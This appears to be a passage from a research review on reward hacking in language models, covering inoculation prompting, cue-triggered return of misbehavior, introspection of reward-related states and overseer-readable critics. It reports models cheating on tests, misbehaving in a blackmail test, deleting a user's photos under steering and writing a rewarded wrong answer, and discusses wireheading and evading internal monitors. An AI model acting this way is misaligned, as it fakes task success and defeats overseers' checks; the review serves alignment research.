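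Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can have this effect, so a model may also fail to show the good habits it learned in training once the prompt is gone. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts requesting the bad behavior worked better than placebo prompts, and that a strong inoculation prompt cut wider misbehavior from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present during testing.

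The wording of the instruction seems to matter less when the model generates its own training examples, as in reinforcement learning. Mallen suggests that if a model hacks after receiving general permission to do so, the permission probably caused the hack, so training strengthens the link between them. Examples from another source may contain a kind of hack that general permission doesn't explain. The instruction then has to describe that hack precisely, which developers can't do unless they know what it is.

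### Teaching the permission in advance

If a model only needs to believe that hacking is acceptable, developers might teach it this before reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model seemed convinced, since it spoke well of reward hacking, defended its view in debates and approved of its own hacks.

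But after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than the models that had never read the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and even its best run was worse than every run without the documents. It also learned to hack faster. Some of the extra misbehavior was there before reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail test.

Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a link the model had already learned between reward hacking and bad character. The method did work when it created a new link. After reading documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions.

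The failure also counts against the idea that permission works only by changing what the model believes about hacking. When developers remove an instruction from the prompt, whatever the model learned to do only in response to it may disappear too, but they can't remove a belief this way. However, there may have been too few documents, compared with everything the model had read before, to change its beliefs very deeply.

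### When the misbehavior comes back

If a model's bad behavior depends on a cue, something similar to the cue might bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on examples that included answers fitting Adolf Hitler's biography. When trained without an inoculation instruction, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question came with the format used in those examples. They then trained ten more copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten said it at most 1% of the time, but with the instruction they said it nearly always. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered it in a substantial share of answers, although the rates varied greatly between copies.

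A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts very similar to it brought the behavior back. So these results show what can go wrong, not what usually happens.

Training a model on its own outputs, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced the problem. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with a prompt that called for them. When they later used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers in training came from another model. Prompts with a similar form but an innocent or opposite meaning had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Training on their own outputs didn't always help other models.

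*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help developers find such triggers. Prompts that brought back more of the behavior also produced internal activity more similar to that produced by the original instruction. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to avoid accidental triggers by using as its cue a made-up token that nobody would type by chance. Prompts containing the token still brought misbehavior back, and prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the token with ordinary English words often did too.

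Inoculation also works poorly for some behaviors. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* studied models that agree with users' false claims. Such a model needs to stop agreeing with the claim and also correct it, and inoculation rarely taught models to make the correction.

Reward hacking also does not always spread into wider misbehavior. Khursheed and colleagues' models showed almost no serious misalignment, even after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Jose and Stastny also note that when Satvik Golechha and colleagues repeated the Anthropic study, they found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

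### Removing the opportunity or permitting the hack

Hiding the tests limits how a model can cheat on its current task, while inoculation, which means telling the model during training that it may cheat, affects what it learns from any cheating that still happens. For the parcel robot, hiding the tests would be like locking the cover of the counter, and inoculation would be like telling the robot during training that it may press the buttons.

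Hiding the tests lowers honest performance, and it may not stop a model from finding hacks during training. Qwen3 4B found hacks even when its prompt didn't mention the loophole.

A model that hacks all the time with permission may remain well behaved, but it won't get better at its task. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the models that learned to hack ended up hacking nearly every time. Once every answer passed, they had almost nothing left to learn from. Developers still need graders that honest work can satisfy and most hacks can't.

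*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests a compromise in which developers label each training task with the kind of evaluation it will receive. The model should then learn how its behavior depends on evaluation quality, so that developers can later request the behavior that goes with a better evaluation. The evidence so far comes from two small experiments.

Developers could also combine the two approaches by hiding tests when the written description is clear enough and permitting the hacks they can't prevent. Researchers could check whether this helps by training four groups of models, with tests visible or hidden and with or without permission to hack, and measuring how often each group cheats and how far the misbehavior spreads. Hidden tests should make hacks rarer, but one hack that a model finds without permission may damage its character more than many hacks it was allowed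 to use.

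## Whether a model can read and report its own reward-related states

Hiding tests or permitting hacks changes what a model can learn from its surroundings. A model might also learn about its reward from its own internal states. The parcel robot's critic estimates the reward still to come, and a robot that could read this estimate would have some information about its reward without a display or a manual.

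A report should pass two tests to count as introspection. It must depend causally on the internal state it describes, and it must convey more than an observer could infer from behavior. Suppose the robot reports that its shift is going well. If engineers lower the critic's estimate and change nothing else, the report should become less positive. If anyone watching the bins could have made the same report, the report isn't evidence that the robot read its critic. Morris and colleagues applied the second test to people by paying observers to guess the weights behind someone else's choices.

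*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) adds the stricter condition that the model must register the state as its own before describing it. If researchers stimulate neurons that push a model to write "love", it may begin a natural sentence such as "I am thinking about" and finish it with "love" only because the stimulation made that word more likely, without having noticed anything.

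### Injecting a thought

Lindsey's main method is concept injection. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", researchers record a model's activity when somebody asks it about dust and subtract its average activity for other words. They then add this pattern to one layer of the network while asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. The model succeeds only if it says yes, names the right concept and reports the injection before it has written the word. Without the last condition, the model might be inferring the injection from its own output.

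Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the result. Another prompt removed a reason to invent a detection by letting the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still detected 18% of injections.

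Failures were much more common than successes. With "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even when it succeeded, it often gave details about how the thought felt that nobody could check.

Later work supports the causal part of the claim. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and which position it reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which tells the model that half the trials are controls.

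None of these injections concerned reward. In the closest experiment, Lindsey told models that they would be rewarded for thinking about a certain word while they wrote an unrelated sentence. The models' internal activity moved towards the word, so models have some control over their internal states, but the researchers measured only the representation of the word, not any expectation of reward.

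### Describing a trained habit

A model might be able to describe what training has made it like even if it cannot read its current state. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of a habit, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, without naming the habit. The models could then describe it, and one trained on insecure code described its own code as insecure.

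The models' descriptions of their own behavior would be useful to overseers, but they're weak evidence of introspection. The models weren't reading the descriptions off examples of their behavior, because they had none in front of them when they answered. Still, the same training might have produced the habit and the description separately, for example by making the model imitate a reckless person's choices and way of talking. An observer who had seen a few of the risky choices could also have given the same description. The training used examples rather than rewards, so the result doesn't show whether a model can report what a reward signal strengthened.

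### A state that models act on but don't report

Sceptics have found many cases where introspection fails. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models had no privileged access to their own understanding of language. The paper also raises the concern that a report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested a state much closer to reward. Earlier researchers had found a direction in the activity of several open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bad experiences. Ferrara pushed the activity of Llama and Qwen models in this direction while the models did neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed.

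The models almost never named pain. Qwen2.5-32B didn't name it in any of 2,880 trials. Llama-3.1-8B did best, naming it in 4 of 120 trials at the highest dose with one form of the question, but it also named pain in 3 of 120 when it saw only the text it had written under the injection. At the dose used in the earlier work, keeping the injection active while the model answered made little difference, and no model named pain more than 1.9% of the time.

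Yet a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy from the models' activity just before they answered. The state also affected what the models did. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16–29% under sadness.

Ordinary copies of the models did better than the models themselves at recognising pain. When the copies read answers written at the highest dose, presented as someone else's, they recognised pain in 15–79% of them, depending on the model. The self-reports therefore failed the second test badly, since they conveyed less than an observer could infer.

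One possible explanation is that developers teach chat models to deny having feelings. Ferrara added an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that earlier researchers had trained to remove this denial. With the adapter, the Qwen models answered differently, even when there was no injection, but still almost never named pain. Sadness and fear did leave a trace in some reports.

These models were fairly small, and Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models tested, so newer models may do better. Pain also differs from reward, and nobody has shown that this direction tracks what training rewarded, or even that it represents the model's own condition. In a related experiment, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) found that models' choices followed the good or bad associations researchers had attached to visits to a place, largely regardless of who was visiting.

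### Finding expected reward inside a model

Other researchers have looked for something like a critic or a prediction error in language models. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B play a simple game in which two left-or-right choices led to a reward. The prompt contained all its earlier choices and rewards. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into simpler features, and found one that rose and fell with the reward prediction error (a correlation of 0.58). When they switched it off, the model played worse. The model had observed access to its rewards, so the result shows how it used rewards it could see.

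Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for signals of reward that the model had no access to. They trained a small network to predict from a model's activity whether its answer to a problem would be correct, then identified the neurons this prediction relied on most, which they call "value neurons". They also found "dopamine neurons", whose activity jumps when the model makes unexpected progress and dips when it makes a mistake.

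Switching off 1% of the neurons in a single layer of Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its score on the MATH500 benchmark from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% when they were value neurons, and to 74.6% when they were chosen at random. Its recall of facts hardly changed. The model may need to track how well it is doing in order to reason, but the difference could also arise because a maths solution is much longer than a factual answer, which gives any damage more chances to cause an error. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because value neurons may overlap with neurons that are unusually active for other reasons.

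In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) wrote conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. They compared Qwen3-8B's activity just before and just after the text satisfied a rule the model had already worked out. The difference gave them a direction they call the value axis. Activity along this direction was also higher for correct code than for code with errors.

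Pushing the model's activity up this axis made it less likely to stop and correct itself on maths problems and reduced the number of comments in its code. Pushing the activity down had the opposite effects. The axis therefore seems to work like a critic that helps determine whether the model carries on or tries something else.

Training can also change what this critic values. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The preferred word scored highest on the axis in 21% of tests before training and 36% afterwards. When the researchers told these copies to use their preferred word in variable names, the copies explained their code less, as if the word had made them more confident. Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov found a similar axis in 2026 by studying models during reinforcement learning, and named it the "functional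 welfare axis".

### Can the model read this signal?

One of Jiang and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing introspection about reward. They gave Qwen3-8B unfinished solutions to maths problems and asked whether each would reach the right answer. Pushing the model up the value axis made it answer yes more often, and pushing it down had the opposite effect. When they asked whether the answer would be *wrong*, both effects reversed, so the push wasn't just favoring the word "yes". The solutions stayed the same, so the change in the answers must have come through the model's internal activity.

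This passes the causal test, but the question was about the solution, not the model's own state. A model can become more confident in an answer without noticing any change inside it. To test introspection, the researchers would have to ask the model whether its confidence had shifted for no good reason, as Lindsey asked models about injected thoughts.

Models also do poorly on the second test. Xu and colleagues asked four small models how confident they were of answering each question correctly before they tried it. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.50. Value neurons scored 0.67 on average and the models' stated confidence scored 0.52. Even the length of the question was a better predictor than stated confidence, scoring 0.62.

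### The answer that training rewarded

While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a natural case of a model in conflict with its own reward. The training data had the wrong answer to a geometry problem, so the model earned more reward for answering 48 than for the correct answer, 24.

The model repeatedly calculated that the answer was 24, then wrote 48. It wrote that it kept typing 48 by accident, suggested that a demon had possessed it, and finally gave 48 as its answer. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems where the training data had the wrong answer.

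Researchers traced the wrong answer, 48, to a feature that pushes the model to write that number. The feature was already active while the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer during training. A feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing and in many long pieces of reasoning that showed no distress. Anthropic estimates that this second feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes.

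The model noticed 48 in its own text, which any reader could also see, but it blamed a demon and didn't identify its reward as the cause. An introspective model might have reported that it felt a pull towards 48 before writing it. A model that also understood its training might have guessed that somebody had marked the wrong answer as correct, and its developers would then have known which problem to fix.

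When Anthropic later asked about answer thrashing, one copy of the model said that being unable to act on what it knew could plausibly cause bad experiences. But Anthropic had shown drafts of its findings to some of the copies it interviewed, so the model may have been reasoning about a description rather than reporting something it remembered or felt.

### Agents with a pain belief

Designers can build something like introspection into an agent instead of looking for it in a trained model. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) gave simple learning agents a "pain belief", which the agents infer from their own rewards. The environment is a grid of 49 squares, one of which contains food, and the agents get 1 point for each step they spend on the food square.

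At each step, the agent calculates its happiness from some combination of the food reward, how that reward compares with what it expected, and how it compares with a fixed aspiration. If happiness is below zero, the agent treats this as a noxious sensation, and otherwise as a harmless one. It then uses a hidden Markov model, a standard method for inferring a hidden state from a series of clues, to estimate the probability that it is in pain. If p is the probability before the sensation o arrives, the updated belief is

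b = P(o|pain) p / [P(o|pain) p + P(o|no pain)(1 − p)]

The reward the agent learns from is its happiness minus w × b, where w sets how much pain matters.

In the "normal" version, the agent has a noxious sensation 80% of the time when it is in pain and 10% of the time when it is not. It starts with a 22% belief that it is in pain, which rises to 70% after a noxious sensation and falls to 6% after a harmless one. In the "chronic" version, the agent starts with a 78% belief that it is in pain, pain tends to persist, and a noxious sensation is 60% likely whether or not the agent is in pain.

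The table shows the average number of steps that the best agents of each kind spent on the food. Agents lived for 2,500 steps when the food stayed still and 5,000 when it moved to another corner every 1,250 steps.

| Happiness based on | Food | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food reward | Stays still | 1,859 | 2,280 | 2,266 |
| Food reward | Moves | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
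| Comparison with expectations | Stays still | 1,973 | 2,296 | 2,295 |
| Comparison with expectations | Moves | 2,371 | 3,896 | 4,198 |

Petrowski and Gašić conclude that self-awareness helps the agents adapt. However, the chronic agent's sensations give it no information about which state it is in, because they are equally likely in either one. Its belief therefore stays at about 78% whatever happens, and it loses a fixed amount of reward at every step. It still did best when the food moved.

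The normal agents in the first two rows don't learn from their sensations either, because the food reward is never negative. Every sensation is therefore harmless, and the belief settles at about 5%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a constant penalty. If an agent's value estimates start at zero, the penalty makes each unsuccessful move look worse than moves it hasn't tried, so the agent keeps exploring. Agents that compared their reward with a fixed aspiration already had such a penalty, and adding pain didn't help them when the food stayed still.

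In the second row, the best version of the chronic agent gets 0.7 for food and loses 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 0.7 to pain, so its reward is about zero on the food and −0.7 everywhere else. It works hard for food that only brings relief, which Petrowski and Gašić compare to addiction. The agent's internal state shapes everything it learns but carries no information about its situation, so an accurate report of that state wouldn't help anybody.

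### What overseers could gain from reports

The best argument for giving a model introspective access is that its reports could reveal mistakes in its training to its overseers. The parcel robot, for example, might report that it had learned to value carrying the same parcel round twice. Its supervisors could then fix the counter before the habit spread.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a confession, a separate account of whether it followed its instructions and took any shortcuts. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and what the model confesses doesn't affect the reward for its answer, so it isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated. OpenAI found that the model often confessed to misbehavior that its answer had hidden, and that training made its confessions modestly more honest.

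A confession can be useful without being introspective. The model can write one by rereading its answer and reasoning, and an observer with the same text could often reach the same conclusion. Confessions also have their own grader, so a reward-seeking model would have an incentive to confess whatever it thought this grader could check and omit the rest.

Models can learn to give reports that depend on their internal states. Ferrara trained adapters to report which direction was active, using text that was identical in every condition. The adapters were right on every new task, but they mostly failed on states they hadn't been trained on, often reporting that nothing had changed. Developers would therefore have to know which states matter before they could train a model to report them.

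### What the model could gain

The argument against access is that it could help a model come to want reward. On Byrnes's account, for that to happen the model must have a concept of reward, and credit assignment must mark that concept as good. Training a model to notice and describe its reward-related states would strengthen the concept. If the training also rewards those descriptions, the model will often be thinking about its reward when reward arrives, which is when Byrnes and Turner expect the thought to gain value.

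Language models already have the concept of reward, but introspection would add a current reading of their own reward-related states. In the regression about the parcel robot, the more accurate this reading was, the less credit went to the parcel. The signals found so far are fairly imprecise before the model starts its answer but become more accurate by the end. A model that could read them well could estimate how it was doing without any clue from its grader.

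Reading the signal might also help a model control it. If a model could push itself up the value axis, it would probably become more confident and stop correcting its mistakes. This would be a mild form of wireheading, though it would raise only the model's estimate of its success, not the reward itself. Training would usually discourage this, because uncorrected mistakes lose reward.

Models have shown no sign yet of trying to raise this signal. When Jiang and colleagues raised the value of one option in a user's message, the model didn't choose it more often. Researchers could test the danger directly by training one group of models to report their value signal and another to report something harmless, then giving both groups a chance to tamper with their reward.

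### Giving the reading only to overseers

Developers may be able to get much of the benefit without teaching the model to introspect. Byrnes suggests dividing an agent's reward into parts, one for each drive, and training a separate critic to predict each part. If the parcel robot's reward is the sum of points for parcels, for its supervisor's approval and for satisfying its curiosity, then

V = V_parcels + V_approval + V_curiosity

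A single critic can show only that the robot likes a plan. Separate critics also show why:

| Plan | Parcels | Approval | Curiosity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort parcels | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Open the counter | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The overseers can see that the robot is going to the counter out of curiosity, even if they don't understand the details of its plan. If the robot uses its critics to plan, the overseers can also change its behavior immediately, without retraining. Halving the weight on curiosity lowers the value of opening the counter to 4.5 and that of sorting to 7.5, so the robot goes back to sorting.

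The critics cover only the questions their designers thought of. Their predictions may also be wrong for a plan the robot has never tried. Byrnes leaves open whether overseers could trust the critics in a very powerful system. Developers train many language models with GRPO, which doesn't use a critic, so they would have to add some.

Jiang and colleagues propose using the value axis in a similar way, to check a model's goals without relying on its self-reports. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that such readings can already be better than self-reports. But if developers train a model against a reading, it may learn to keep the reading low while pursuing the same plan, like the apple-collecting agent that learned to move its blocks a little at a time.

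Keeping this information from the model is also hard. A robot's critic can run on a separate network that the robot can't access, but a language model's value axis is part of the activity that produces its answers. Ferrara's models did not report pain until a small amount of training taught them to report it perfectly. Further training could similarly teach a model to use its value signal, whether or not its developers intended this.
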